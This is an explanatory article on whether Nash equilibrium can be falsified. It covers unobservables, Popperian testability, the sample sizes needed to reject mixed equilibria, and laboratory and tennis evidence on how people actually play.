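# Nash equilibrium as a falsifiable theory: why a model with nothing unobserved is easy to reject

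## What is Nash equilibrium, and what would it mean to falsify it?

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each player in a game, where no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The mathematician John Nash introduced the idea around 1950. Economists and political scientists now use it as their standard way to predict behaviour when the result of one person's choice depends on what others choose, as with bidders in an auction or a manager and an auditor.

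Nash equilibrium can be wrong as a prediction about people, though not as mathematics. In *The paradox of monotone structural QRE*, Velez and Brown (2019) regard its plain version as easy to falsify. (QRE stands for quantal response equilibrium, a variant of Nash equilibrium in which players respond noisily to their payoffs.) Velez and Brown use "falsify" in a fairly technical sense that draws on both game theory and the philosophy of science.

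### Games and equilibrium

A game in normal form consists of a list of players, a list of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. Each player chooses without seeing the others' choices. The payoffs are utilities, numbers that measure how much a player wants each outcome and need not be amounts of money.

A player who always picks the same action uses a pure strategy. A mixed strategy gives each action a probability, as when someone tosses a coin to decide between two actions. Mixing makes the outcome uncertain, so the theory ranks strategies by expected utility, which is the sum of the outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability. For example, a 1/10 chance of a utility of 9 and a 9/10 chance of 0 give an expected utility of 0.9.

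A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected utility available against the strategies the others are using. In a Nash equilibrium every player's strategy is a best response to the rest. In symbols, a profile of strategies σ is an equilibrium if, for every player *i* and every alternative strategy σ′ᵢ,

Uᵢ(σ) ≥ Uᵢ(σ₋ᵢ, σ′ᵢ),

where Uᵢ is player *i*'s expected utility and σ₋ᵢ stands for the strategies of everyone else.

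Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players may mix. He also gave an equivalent condition that is much easier to calculate with. In equilibrium, a player puts positive probability on an action only if no other action would give a higher expected payoff against the other players' strategies. This is because a mixed strategy's expected payoff is a weighted average of its actions' expected payoffs, so moving weight from a worse action to a better one always raises it. Any two actions a player mixes between must therefore have the same expected payoff.

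Nash equilibrium assumes that players are perfect maximisers and that their beliefs about one another match the probabilities of what the others actually do (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018, *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*). A player who responds perfectly to a wrong guess meets the first assumption but not the second.

A game may have several equilibria. In one of Nash's own examples, both players get 1 if they choose the same one of two options, and both lose 10 if they don't. They are in equilibrium if both choose the first option, if both choose the second, or if each tosses a coin to decide. The definition gives no way of choosing among the three.

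### A matching game with one equilibrium

The following game has only one Nash equilibrium, which makes it convenient for testing. Row chooses Up or Down and Column chooses Left or Right. Each cell gives Row's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 9, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Down** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Row wants to match (Up with Left, or Down with Right), and Column wants to avoid a match. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, compare this kind of conflict to a penalty kick, where the goalkeeper hopes to dive the way the ball goes and the kicker hopes to send it the other way. The payoffs come from an experiment that the economist Jack Ochs published in 1995.

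No pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium here. At Up and Left, Column would switch to Right. Row would then get nothing and switch to Down, after which Column would go back to Left and Row back to Up. There is also no equilibrium in which one player mixes and the other always plays the same action. If Row always played Up, Column would always play Right, and Row would then want to play Down.

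So both players must mix, and each must be indifferent between their two actions. The probability that Row plays Up is *p*, and the probability that Column plays Left is *q*.

- Row expects 9*q* from Up and 1 − *q* from Down. These are equal when 9*q* = 1 − *q*, so *q* = 1/10.
- Column expects 1 − *p* from Left and *p* from Right. These are equal when *p* = 1/2.

In the only Nash equilibrium, Row plays Up half the time and Column plays Left one time in ten. Row's expected payoff is 0.9 and Column's is 0.5.

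Each player's equilibrium mix depends only on the other player's payoffs. If we replace the 9 with any positive number *X*, the first condition becomes *Xq* = 1 − *q*, so *q* = 1/(1 + *X*). Column plays Left one time in five when *X* = 4 and half the time when *X* = 1, while Row plays Up half the time in every case. Even a ninefold increase in the reward for Up doesn't change how often Row plays it, because if Row did lean towards Up, Column's best response would be to play Right every time, and Up would then earn nothing.

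As long as Column plays Left one time in ten, Row earns 0.9 from any mix. Row therefore has no reason of its own to prefer 1/2 to, say, 7/10, but only 1/2 keeps Column indifferent.

### What a theory is

Velez and Brown divide the quantities in a theory into observables and unobservables. Observables are what the researcher sees, which in a game are the payoffs and how often people play each action. Velez and Brown consider it reasonable to treat these as observed in laboratory experiments, where the experimenter sets the payoffs, though a researcher who cannot see the payoffs faces a different problem. Unobservables are quantities the researcher does not see but adds to the theory to help explain what is seen, and a probability distribution describes how they vary.

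An example without any strategy in it may help. A commuter can take a bus, which needs 30 minutes, or a train, which needs 40. She takes whichever will be quicker that morning. The train always runs on time. Roadworks sometimes delay the bus, and she checks for delays before leaving home, but the researcher has no record of them and knows only the share of mornings on which she took the bus. That share is the observable and the delay is the unobservable. (Suppose, to avoid ties, that the delay is never exactly ten minutes.)

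If the delay exceeds ten minutes on 30% of mornings, she takes the bus on the other 70%. That assumption about delays, together with the bus share it implies, is a model. A theory is a collection of models. Formally, it is a pair (U, S), where U is the set of distributions of unobservables that the theory allows and S is a rule that gives the observables each distribution permits. S(U) is the set of all observables permitted under at least one distribution in U.

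A theory is falsifiable if S(U) is a proper subset of all the possible observables, in other words if at least one thing that could conceivably turn up in the data would contradict it. The other two terms compare a theory with a phenomenon, which is the class of behaviour that the researcher wants to study. Suppose the phenomenon is "she takes the bus on at least half of mornings". A theory is well-specified for it if the theory can generate every share from 50% to 100%. A theory is consistent with it if the theory generates no share outside that range. Three theories of the bus delay come out differently:

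| Delays that the theory allows | Bus shares it permits | Falsifiable | Well-specified | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, ever | Exactly 100% | Yes | No | Yes |
| Over ten minutes on at most half of mornings | 50% to 100% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Any delays at all | 0% to 100% | No | Yes | No |

The theory with no delays has what Velez and Brown call a trivial distribution of unobservables. No hidden factor can change what she does, so a single morning on the train refutes the theory. No evidence could refute the theory that allows any delays, because some pattern of roadworks would account for whatever share the researcher finds. Adding distributions to U makes a theory more likely to be well-specified but less likely to be falsifiable, and Velez and Brown see much of the dispute over noisy versions of Nash equilibrium as an instance of this conflict.

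Nash equilibrium resembles the theory with no delays. Its set U contains a single trivial distribution, and S permits all pairs of payoffs and frequencies in which the frequencies form a Nash equilibrium for those payoffs. For the matching game, the theory allows only the point (1/2, 1/10) among all combinations of *p* and *q* between 0 and 1.

How much the theory rules out depends on the game. Nash includes an example in which each player's payoff depends only on what the other player does. Nobody can gain or lose by changing their own action, so every pair of strategies is an equilibrium, and no experiment with that game could produce evidence against the theory. The theory is falsifiable because it permits much less in other games.

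### Swans and ravens

The demand that scientific theories be falsifiable comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya (2017), in *General revealed preference theory*, illustrate it with two claims about swans. One black swan refutes the universal claim "All swans are white". The existential claim "There is a black swan" can't be refuted by any number of white swans, because the black one may be somewhere nobody has looked. Popper (1959), in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, makes the same point about ravens, and adds that natural laws are in effect prohibitions. The law of conservation of energy, for instance, amounts to the claim that there is no perpetual motion machine.

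Nash's condition can also be stated as a prohibition. In any game, no player uses an action when another would give a higher payoff against what the others are doing. A researcher who knows the payoffs and the frequencies of play can observe everything in that statement, so data can violate it directly.

Unobservables make a theory harder to falsify because they reintroduce "there is" claims. To call someone a utility maximiser is to claim that *there is* some utility function that fits their choices. Chambers and colleagues point out that a researcher could reject any finite number of utility functions without refuting this claim, since infinitely many would remain. Sometimes the claim can still be refuted. Suppose a person strictly prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea. A utility function that fitted these preferences would have to give tea a higher number than itself,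 so the three observations rule out every utility function at once. The existential claim about utility can therefore be restated as a universal claim about choices, that such cycles never occur.

Chambers and colleagues prove that this translation is available for a large class of economic theories. Roughly, if a theory would consist of universal claims if its hidden relations were visible, then it is equivalent to a set of universal claims about only what the researcher can see. Those claims may be weak or even empty. For the commuter whose delays are restricted to at most fifty-fifty, the translation is "the bus share is never below half", but for the commuter whose delays could be anything, there is nothing to test.

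Popper allowed that an existential claim can add to what a theory predicts when it is combined with other claims. Chemists searched in vain for element 72 (hafnium) when they had little more to go on than the claim that it existed. They found it after the physicist Niels Bohr deduced several of its properties from his theory of the atom. Similarly, the claim that an unseen disturbance affects a player's payoffs becomes testable only when further assumptions restrict that disturbance.

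### Empirical content

Theories often make claims that no data could check. Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya (2014), in *The Axiomatic Structure of Empirical Content*, define the empirical content of a theory as the "least restrictive observationally equivalent theory". This is the weakest theory that still rules out all the data the original rules out.

Their standard example, from the 2010 working paper of the same title by Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya, compares two theories of choice. In the first, people choose according to a complete and transitive ranking of the options. The second makes the stronger claim that people maximise a numerical utility function. Suppose someone ranks bundles of wine and bread by the amount of wine, and uses bread only to break ties. This ranking is complete and transitive, but no utility function represents it if the amounts can vary continuously. Yet any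 finite list of this person's choices fits some utility function. The stronger claim therefore excludes no additional data, and the two theories have the same empirical content.

In the notation of Velez and Brown, the content of a theory is S(U), the set of observables it permits. Two different theories can permit the same set. For example, a second commuter's bus is never late, but on at most half of mornings she misreads the timetable and takes the train by mistake. Her bus share therefore also lies between 50% and 100%, and a researcher who sees only that share could not tell whether delays or mistakes explain it.

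A theory's content also depends on what the researcher can record, and the 2010 paper corrects a common reading of Popper on this point. Suppose the data include only reports that a person likes one option at least as much as another, never reports that the person does not. The claim "everyone likes every option at least as much as every other" is universal, but such data could not contradict it. To be fully testable, a theory must consist of claims that certain recordable observations never occur together.

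### Falsifying a frequency

Frequencies of play cannot logically contradict the equilibrium of the matching game the way a black swan contradicts "all swans are white." If Row plays Up with probability 1/2, any finite sequence of Ups and Downs is possible, including a hundred Ups in a row, though some are wildly improbable.

What makes a test feasible is the law of large numbers, or Bernoulli's theorem. Popper explains it by way of "fair samples", stretches of a random sequence in which the observed frequency lies within some small chosen distance of the true probability. As the stretches get longer, the proportion of them that are fair samples approaches one. Suppose Row plays Up in 60 rounds out of 100. A true probability of 1/2 would produce a count at least that far from 50, in one direction or the other, about 6% of the time, and few researchers would reject the theory on that basis.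 If Row plays Up in 600 rounds out of 1,000, the corresponding figure is less than one in a billion. (Both figures treat the rounds as independent draws, which is itself an assumption about people who can remember the previous round.)

Velez and Brown call a theory falsifiable when some finite set of data would let a researcher conclude, with reasonable confidence, that the theory does not permit the distribution that generated the data. The researcher decides how much confidence is reasonable.

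A single choice can still logically contradict an equilibrium that gives that choice a probability of exactly zero. As Nash observed, no equilibrium uses an action that has a lower payoff than another whatever the opponents do. If the researcher has the payoffs right, a player who chooses such an action even once contradicts the theory, just as one black swan contradicts the claim that all swans are white.

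## Why does a theory with nothing unobserved fail so easily?

Velez and Brown put their claim about Nash equilibrium into a single sentence. Nash theory, as they define it, "associates with a trivial distribution of unobservables the set of all degenerate outcomes", and they regard a theory of that form as easy to falsify. In symbols, the set is

{(u, σ) : σ ∈ N(Γ(u))}.

Here u lists every player's payoff for every combination of actions, Γ(u) is the game with those payoffs, and N(Γ(u)) is the set of its Nash equilibria.

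A researcher in a laboratory observes both the payoffs and the players' choices, so she has no unobserved factor, like the commuter's roadworks, to adjust after seeing the data. Given the payoffs in the matching game, the only equilibrium has Row playing Up half the time, so if Row plays Up 60% of the time, the theory is wrong about Row.

### Two meanings of "degenerate"

A probability distribution is degenerate when all its weight is on one value. Velez and Brown apply the term to the pair of payoffs and frequencies. Suppose fifty groups from the same population play the matching game, and the researcher plots each group's underlying frequencies as a point (*p*, *q*) on a square. If something hidden differed between the groups, the points could spread out. Nash theory puts all fifty at (1/2, 1/10). Individual choices still vary because Row is mixing, so a run of Up, Up, Down, Up is normal,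 but the probabilities behind those choices have to stay fixed.

The political scientist Curtis Signorino uses "degenerate" for choice probabilities of zero or one. *Structure and Uncertainty in Discrete Choice Models* (Signorino 2003) considers a game in which one player either ends the game or passes the move to another, who then picks between two outcomes. Suppose nobody makes mistakes, everyone (including the researcher) knows the payoffs, and there are no ties. The second mover is then certain to take the outcome he prefers. The first mover foresees this, so her choice is certain as well. The equilibrium of the matching game is degenerate in Velez and Brown's sense but not in Signorino's, because Row and Column both give positive probability to both of their actions.

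One observation of a choice is enough to reject a theory that gives that choice zero probability, but a theory that is degenerate only in Velez and Brown's sense takes many observations to reject.

### Actions with a predicted probability of zero

Researchers often compare models by their likelihood, the probability that a model gives to the data they collected. If the choices are independent, the likelihood is the product of the probabilities of each choice, so if the model gives even one observed choice a probability of zero, the likelihood is zero.

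Suppose 1,000 people choose between two actions, one of which pays more whatever the opponent does. Nash theory assigns probability one to the better action. If 999 people choose it and one person doesn't, the theory's likelihood is zero, the same as if all 1,000 had chosen the worse action. A model in which everyone tosses a coin gives the data a probability of (1/2)^1000, which is tiny but more than zero. The coin-tossing model therefore has the higher likelihood, although it is wrong about nearly everyone and Nash theory is wrong about one person.

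This happens often with real data. Wright and Leyton-Brown's *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (2013) pooled ten sets of laboratory data, covering 13,863 choices in 142 two-player games. In 82% of the games, at least one person chose an action that had probability zero in every Nash equilibrium, so the theory, read literally, makes the data from those games impossible. Because one such choice is enough to count a game, the figure doesn't show how many players departed from equilibrium. Experimenters had also picked the games, sometimes because they expected Nash equilibrium to do badly in them.

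Loosening the definition of equilibrium doesn't help much. In an ε-equilibrium, no player could gain more than some small amount ε by switching strategy. Wright and Leyton-Brown point out that such an equilibrium can still assign probability zero to an action. Every game also has infinitely many ε-equilibria, which makes it harder to say what the theory predicts.

Researchers usually assume instead that each player follows the equilibrium most of the time and otherwise picks an action at random. Wright and Leyton-Brown estimated the rate of random play from part of their data. *General Social Agents* (2025), which compares the predictions of AI agents with those of several game-theoretic models, fixes the rate at 20% and cites evidence that 20–30% suits human play. With two actions and a 20% rate, an action that equilibrium rules out gets a probability of 10%, so the likelihood is no longer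 zero. But the researcher can't observe whether a given player was following the equilibrium or choosing at random. The distribution of unobservables is therefore no longer trivial, and she is no longer testing the theory that Velez and Brown describe.

A likelihood of zero can rule out even a correct model. Healy and Park studied cross-validation, in which researchers fit a model to part of the data and score it on the rest. If a flexible model happens to fit its part perfectly, the estimated noise is zero. One wrong prediction in the remaining data then gives the model a likelihood of zero, even if that model, with a little noise, produced the data. A likelihood of zero is therefore strong evidence against the claim that players *never* do something, but rather weak evidence about how well the rest of the model describes them.

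### Frequencies strictly between zero and one

To reject the prediction that Row plays Up half the time, the researcher needs enough plays to tell the true probability from 1/2. The closer the true probability is to 1/2, the more plays the researcher needs.

Two conventions go into the calculation. A test at the 5% level rejects a true theory 5% of the time, and a test with 80% power rejects a false one 80% of the time. If *p*₀ is the predicted probability and *p*₁ the true one, the required number of independent plays is roughly

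n = [ (1.96 √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀) ]².

The formula uses the normal approximation given for tests of this kind in *Sample sizes required*, a page in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards agency. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The square roots measure how much a single play varies under each probability.

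Suppose Row's true probability of playing Up is 60%. The top of the fraction is about 0.98 + 0.41 = 1.39 and the bottom is 0.1, so the number of plays needed is the square of 13.9, or about 194. With that many plays, the test rejects 1/2 if the share of Ups is above about 57% or below about 43%. The share will exceed 57% about four times in five.

| True probability of Up | Independent plays needed to reject 1/2 |
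|---|---|
| 60% | 194 |
| 55% | 783 |
| 52% | about 4,900 |
| 51% | about 19,600 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of plays needed. Column's prediction is somewhat easier to reject, because a share near 10% varies less from sample to sample than a share near 50%. If Column really plays Left 20% of the time, about 86 plays are enough.

So rejecting a mixed equilibrium can take many plays. Wright and Leyton-Brown's collection has about 98 choices per game on average. With that many plays, a test would have only about an even chance of rejecting a predicted probability of 1/2 when the true probability is 60%, and a smaller chance with fewer plays. The theory is vulnerable because no deviation is too small to detect eventually. Row could play Up 51% of the time without lowering its expected payoff, as long as Column keeps to the equilibrium, and an experimenter who observed enough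 plays would still reject the theory.

A large sample does not always lead to rejection. Gauriot, Page and Wooders examined nearly half a million tennis serves and found that the men's win rates were close to the theory's prediction.

### Independence

An equilibrium fixes more than each player's own frequency. Players choose without seeing each other's choices, and expected utility in a Nash equilibrium multiplies their probabilities together, so the theory also implies how often each *combination* of actions occurs. In the matching game the predictions are:

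| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 5% | 45% |
| **Down** | 5% | 45% |

Suppose the data instead show Up and Left in 10% of rounds, Up and Right in 40%, Down and Right in 50%, and Down and Left never. Row still plays Up half the time and Column still plays Left one time in ten, exactly as the equilibrium predicts. But Column plays Left only when Row plays Up, and Row's average payoff is 1.4 instead of 0.9. Perhaps Row has found a way to predict Column's choices, or both are reacting to some signal. Either way, the combinations of choices contradict the equilibrium.

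In repeated play, equilibrium also restricts how choices can vary over time. *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (Walker and Wooders, 2001) models each point in a tennis match as a small game in which the server aims left or right and the receiver guesses which. Equilibrium requires each player to treat the current point as if it were the only one, so choices shouldn't depend on past serves and their results, or on the score, except where the score changes the odds of winning the point.

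Walker and Wooders based this on a theorem that later appeared in Walker, Wooders and Amir (2011), *Equilibrium play in matches*. The theorem covers two-player matches in which one player wins each point and winning points helps a player win the match. If every point has only one equilibrium, the match's only equilibrium is for both players to play the equilibrium of each point.

A Row player who strictly alternates between Up and Down plays Up exactly half the time and would pass any test of that frequency. But a Column player who noticed the pattern could avoid a match in every round. Switching too often is common in milder forms, and even the professionals in Walker and Wooders' data did it too much for their serves to be independent. The sample sizes in the table above assume independent plays, so this switching makes them inaccurate too. It pulls the observed share towards 1/2, which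 hides departures from the predicted frequency.

Whether the theory requires independence over time depends on how the experimenter arranges the rounds. In the matching game, unlike in tennis, which is a game of pure conflict, both players can do better than in equilibrium. If they play Up and Left in four rounds out of ten and mismatch in the other six, Row averages 3.6 and Column 0.6, compared with 0.9 and 0.5 in equilibrium. When the same two people play with no fixed end, and both care enough about later rounds, this pattern can be an equilibrium of the long game, in which they punish cheating by returning to ordinary mixing. An experimenter can prevent this by announcing the last round in advance or by giving everyone a new opponent each round.

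### Beliefs

The theory is even easier to reject if the experimenter also asks players what they expect their opponents to do. In an experiment reported in *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, Friedman and Ward (2019) had people play matching games much like this one, with six different values for Row's large payoff. Each game came up several times. Players chose actions and stated their beliefs, and they did not learn the results along the way.

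Before presenting any data, Friedman and Ward say they expect the assumptions of Nash equilibrium to be "trivially rejected", because a single failure to best respond, or any variance in beliefs, would contradict them.

In the matching game, a Row player who believes that Column will play Left with probability 3/10 expects 2.7 from Up and 0.7 from Down. Down is a best response only if she believes that the probability of Left is 1/10 or lower. If she plays Down anyway, that one choice is enough to reject the theory. Choice frequencies alone would not reveal her mistake, because Row plays Down half the time in equilibrium.

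The theory also fails if beliefs vary, for a similar reason. Actions can vary from round to round, but Column plays Left with a fixed probability, and Row's belief must equal that probability. If Row says 10% on one occasion and 20% on another, at least one answer is wrong.

People may not report their beliefs accurately. Someone who holds a steady belief of 10% might say 10 one time and 12 the next. Friedman and Ward argue that, under mild assumptions, their data show that the underlying beliefs vary too. Still, a test that uses stated beliefs is partly a test of the reporting, and one odd answer from one person would be a poor reason to reject the theory.

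### Why most games have only a few equilibria

Nash theory usually permits only a handful of points in the space of possible frequencies, essentially because an equilibrium has to satisfy as many equations as it has unknowns. A theory that permitted a large region of that space would be much harder to reject.

Datta, in *Finding All Nash Equilibria of a Finite Game Using Polynomial Algebra*, writes out the equations for any finite game. Besides the probability of each action, the unknowns include each action's shortfall, the amount by which it pays less than the player's equilibrium payoff. The matching game has four actions in all, so there are eight unknowns, and there are also eight equations:

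- Two make payoff plus shortfall the same for both of a player's actions, one equation for each player.
- Four require each action to have either a probability of zero or a shortfall of zero.
- Two make each player's probabilities add up to one.

Any solution without negative numbers is a Nash equilibrium. A system with as many equations as unknowns normally has isolated solutions, just as two lines in a plane normally cross at one point. In the matching game, substitution reduces the equations to two lines on the square of frequencies, where Column is indifferent along *p* = 1/2 and Row along *q* = 1/10.

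Lines can also coincide, but only for special payoffs. *Existence of Multilateral Nash equilibria for families of games* (Blagojević and Schütte, 2026) summarises the classic results. John Harsanyi proved in 1973 that almost every finite game has finitely many equilibria, and Robert Wilson had shown in 1971 that the number is almost always odd. The matching game has one, and Nash's game of picking the same option has three. "Almost every" means that the exceptional payoffs take up zero volume among all possible payoffs, so payoffs drawn at random from a continuous range have zero probability of being exceptional. For almost all games, nearby games have the same number of equilibria, according to *Is Having a Unique Equilibrium Robust?* (2009), so a tiny error in the payoffs doesn't create new ones.

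A finite set of points has no area on a square, and no volume in the higher-dimensional spaces that describe games with more players or actions. Even if the researcher accepted any result within one percentage point of the equilibrium for each player, the theory would allow only 0.04% of the square in the matching game.

Real behaviour can still satisfy the theory. Some equilibria lie at the corners of the square, where everybody does the same thing, and people can easily end up exactly at a corner. If one button pays $10 and another pays nothing, whatever anyone else does, a whole group may well press the first. The argument about volume is a bigger problem for mixed equilibria, because few forces would push a population to precisely 10% and hold it there.

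### Games in which the theory excludes little or nothing

Experimenters like round numbers and often give two outcomes the same payoff, so exceptional games turn up in laboratories more often than they would if payoffs were drawn at random. These games can have complicated sets of equilibria. Blagojević and Schütte quote a theorem of Datta's that any shape definable by polynomial equations, such as a circle or the surface of a doughnut, matches the set of fully mixed equilibria of some three-player game.

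Velez and Brown give a simpler example with infinitely many equilibria. Player 1 has three actions and Player 2 has two. Each cell lists Player 1's payoff first.

| | *a*₁ | *a*₂ | *a*₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ***b*₁** | 100, 100 | 100, 100 | 100, 100 |
| ***b*₂** | 101, 0 | 102, 0 | 104, 0 |

Player 2 gets 100 from *b*₁ and nothing from *b*₂, so in equilibrium Player 2 always plays *b*₁. Player 1 then gets 100 from every action, so any mix of the three is a best response. Player 1s could choose *a*₁ 80% of the time or never, and either would be an equilibrium. No data about Player 1 alone could therefore count against the theory, but a single Player 2 who chooses *b*₂ contradicts it. Velez and Brown picture all possible behaviour in this game as a solid prism, with the equilibria filling its top face. A face has no volume, so the theory excludes nearly all possible behaviour even though it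 allows infinitely many equilibria.

Nash theory rules out no behavior in games like Nash's example mentioned earlier, where no player's action affects their own payoff. In the simplest such game, everyone always receives the same amount. But if an experimenter adds one cent to each of Row's payoffs from Up, the theory predicts that Row will play Up every time, just as it would if she added a thousand dollars. Much of the reason the theory is easy to reject is that people respond to the size of a reward, and the theory makes no allowance for carelessness about a cent.

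Having several equilibria makes the theory harder to reject in a different way. Wright and Leyton-Brown note that the prediction isn't well defined without a rule for choosing among them, so they reported how well the best-fitting and worst-fitting equilibria did, along with the average over all of them. The best-fitting equilibrium can be identified only after seeing the data, so the best-case result can't be used to forecast.

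Pooling results across groups makes the problem worse. In Nash's game of picking the same option, suppose 70% of pairs settle on the first option and 30% on the second. The pooled frequency is 70%, which matches none of the three equilibria, even though every pair is in one. A researcher who looks only at the pooled figure would reject the theory by mistake. She could avoid this by allowing for pairs settling on different equilibria, but that would reintroduce a hidden variable.

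The argument also assumes that the researcher knows the payoffs. In the matching game, how often Column is predicted to play Left depends on the ratio between Row's two possible rewards, so a researcher who knows nothing about that ratio can rule out only two frequencies for Column, never playing Left and always playing it.

Walker and Wooders faced this problem in tennis. They didn't know the server's chances of winning the point for each combination of serve and guess, and video doesn't show which way the receiver was guessing. They therefore couldn't calculate how often a player should serve left. They could test indifference, meaning that a server who uses both sides wins equally often on each, but a server can satisfy that condition at any frequency of serving left.

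## What has been found when people's play is compared with Nash equilibrium?

In laboratory experiments, people have mostly failed to play mixed equilibria. Walker and Wooders wrote in 2001 that the theory "has not fared well" in some forty years of such experiments. Professional athletes have come much closer to equilibrium, although a recent analysis of tennis disputes this. The laboratory deviations from equilibrium vary in size and direction from game to game. One experiment came closer to equilibrium than the others, and its author took it as support for the theory.

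### O'Neill's card game

In 1987, Barry O'Neill published an experiment in which two players each choose an Ace, a Two, a Three or a Joker and reveal their cards at the same time. Player 1 wins if both cards are Jokers, or if they are two different number cards (the Ace counts as a number). Player 2 wins otherwise.

Suppose Player 1 plays the Joker with probability *j* and splits the rest evenly among the number cards. If Player 2 plays the Joker, Player 1 wins with probability *j*. If Player 2 plays a number card, Player 1 wins with probability (2/3)(1 − *j*), because two of the three numbers differ from it. Player 2 is indifferent when these are equal, which gives *j* = 2/5. The same calculation gives 2/5 for Player 2, so in equilibrium both players choose the Joker 40% of the time and each number card 20% of the time.

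O'Neill paid the winner of each round a nickel and the loser nothing. The course slides *Mixed-Strategy Equilibrium (MSE)* point out that with only two possible outcomes, a player's attitude to risk makes no difference. The game is also pure conflict, like tennis, so the only equilibrium of the repeated game is to mix independently in every round. In games of this kind, Nash equilibrium coincides with John von Neumann's older idea of minimax play, and many of the papers use that name. Twenty-five fixed pairs played 105 rounds each.

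On average, people play the Joker about as often as the equilibrium rate of 40%. The individual figures that Walker and Wooders list give a share of 36.2% for the Player 1s, 42.6% for the Player 2s and 39.4% overall. But the gaps for the two roles, though small, are too large to put down to chance. The players in each role made 2,625 choices in total, and independent draws at 40% would give a share within two percentage points of 40% about 19 times in 20.

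Individual players were much further off, with Joker shares ranging from 16% to 72%. Fourteen of the fifty were more than ten percentage points away from 40%, compared with the two or so expected if everyone had chosen the Joker with 40% probability. In one pair, Player 2 chose the Joker in 72% of rounds. As long as Player 2 kept this up, Player 1 could have won 72% of the time by always playing the Joker, but played it in only a third of rounds and won 42% overall.

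Brown and Rosenthal (1990), in *Testing the Minimax Hypothesis*, reanalyzed O'Neill's data and found less support for equilibrium than he had. They found strong evidence that choices were correlated over time, and several players were responding to their opponents' past moves. If an opponent mixes independently, past moves don't help predict the next one, so Brown and Rosenthal inferred that the players didn't believe their opponents were playing the equilibrium. They also found no sign that play moved towards equilibrium with experience.

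Walker and Wooders later ran two more tests on the same data. A player in equilibrium should win equally often with the Joker and with the other cards. They rejected this at the 5% level for 10 of the 50 players, when chance alone would produce two or three rejections. They also rejected independence of choices over time for 15 players, 13 of whom switched between Jokers and number cards too often.

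So players did not choose at the equilibrium frequencies, and their choices were not independent over time or between players. The averages concealed most of this because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Someone who plays the Joker 25% of the time and someone who plays it 55% of the time average exactly 40%, but an alert opponent could exploit either.

### The own-payoff effect

In the matching game from the first section, Row's equilibrium probability of playing Up is 1/2 however large the reward for Up. Jack Ochs tested this in 1995 by setting the reward *X* at 1, 4 and 9 in three games. According to Goeree and colleagues, sixteen people took part in each game, kept the same role throughout and faced randomly chosen opponents over 56 to 64 rounds.

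With *X* = 1, both players chose each action about half the time, as predicted. With the larger rewards, Row played Up more often than Down, and the share of Up rose with the reward. Researchers call this the own-payoff effect, and it persisted even after 50 rounds. When McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber (2000) ran the *X* = 9 game with payoffs of 90 and 10 cents, Row played Up between 61% and 68% of the time in each of six sessions, according to the figures that Goeree and colleagues reproduce.

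Column also departed from equilibrium, playing Left about 23% of the time in those sessions instead of 10%. At that rate, Row earned about 20 cents a round from Up and 8 cents from Down, so neither player was close to the indifference that equilibrium requires.

Goeree and Holt, in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (2001), found a far larger effect among people who played only once. They tested two versions of each game. People behaved much as Nash equilibrium predicts in the "treasure" version, but the prediction failed in the "contradiction" version, which had different payoffs. The players were economics students at the University of Virginia who had first practised on a different game and played for money.

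In Goeree and Holt's matching game, Row receives 80 cents for a match and 40 cents otherwise, and Column receives the reverse. They then changed only Row's payoff when the result is Top and Left. Fifty students played each version, 25 in each role.

| Row's payoff at Top and Left | Top, predicted | Top, observed | Left, predicted | Left, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 cents | 50% | 48% | 50% | 48% |
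| 320 cents | 50% | 96% | 12.5% | 16% |
| 44 cents | 50% | 8% | 91% | 80% |

A sample of only 25 choices is enough to reject the prediction that Row players choose Top half the time. If they did, a split at least as lopsided as 24 to 1 would occur in about one of every 650,000 such samples.

The first line of the table is weaker evidence for equilibrium than it looks, because we would expect the same result if everyone chose by tossing a coin. Goeree and Holt suggest that the mixed equilibrium matches play in the symmetric game "only by coincidence".

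Column's figures are fairly close to the prediction in all three versions, but this shouldn't count as a partial success, because Column has a reason to mix only if Row is mixing evenly. When 96% of Row players choose Top, Column expects about 78 cents from Right and 42 from Left, and should never choose Left. The 16% of Column players who did choose Left made Top the better action for Row, worth about 85 cents against 74 for Bottom. So nearly all the Row players made a best response to Column's actual choices, and the equilibrium failed because a few Column players didn't make a best response to Row's.

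Goeree and Holt looked for contradictions, so their results can't be used to estimate how often Nash equilibrium fails. But they found that a change in payoffs can move play from one end of the range to the other when the theory predicts no movement. Inexperience doesn't fully explain this, since the effect was smaller but still strong when other groups played the same three games for ten rounds. Goeree and Louis (2018), in *M Equilibrium*, also found that choices differed substantially across five matching games with the same Nash prediction.

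### When mistakes are cheap

In the traveler's dilemma, two people each name a whole number from 180 to 300. Both receive the lower of the two numbers, and whoever named the higher one also pays a penalty *R* to the other. If both plan to name 300, either can do better by naming 299 and receiving 299 + *R*. The other would then do better by naming 298, and the same reasoning leads down to 180. For any penalty above 1, the only equilibrium is for both to name 180.

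Goeree and Holt had 50 people play once with a penalty of *R* = 180 and once with *R* = 5. With the large penalty, close to 80% named 180 or a number near it, and the average was 201. With the small penalty, roughly the same share named a number at the top of the range, and the average was 280.

Which mistakes are expensive depends on the penalty, *R*. Against someone who names 180, a person who names 300 ends up with 175 instead of 180 if *R* is 5, but with nothing if *R* is 180. Against someone who names 300, a person who names the equilibrium number, 180, gets 185 if *R* is 5, when naming 300 as well would bring in 300. The equilibrium is the same for both penalties because it depends only on whether undercutting the other person increases the payoff, regardless of the size of the increase.

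Practice moves people toward the equilibrium only when the penalty is large. Goeree and Holt also report an earlier experiment in which people played repeatedly with changing partners and could name numbers from 80 to 200. The equilibrium was 80, the lowest number allowed.

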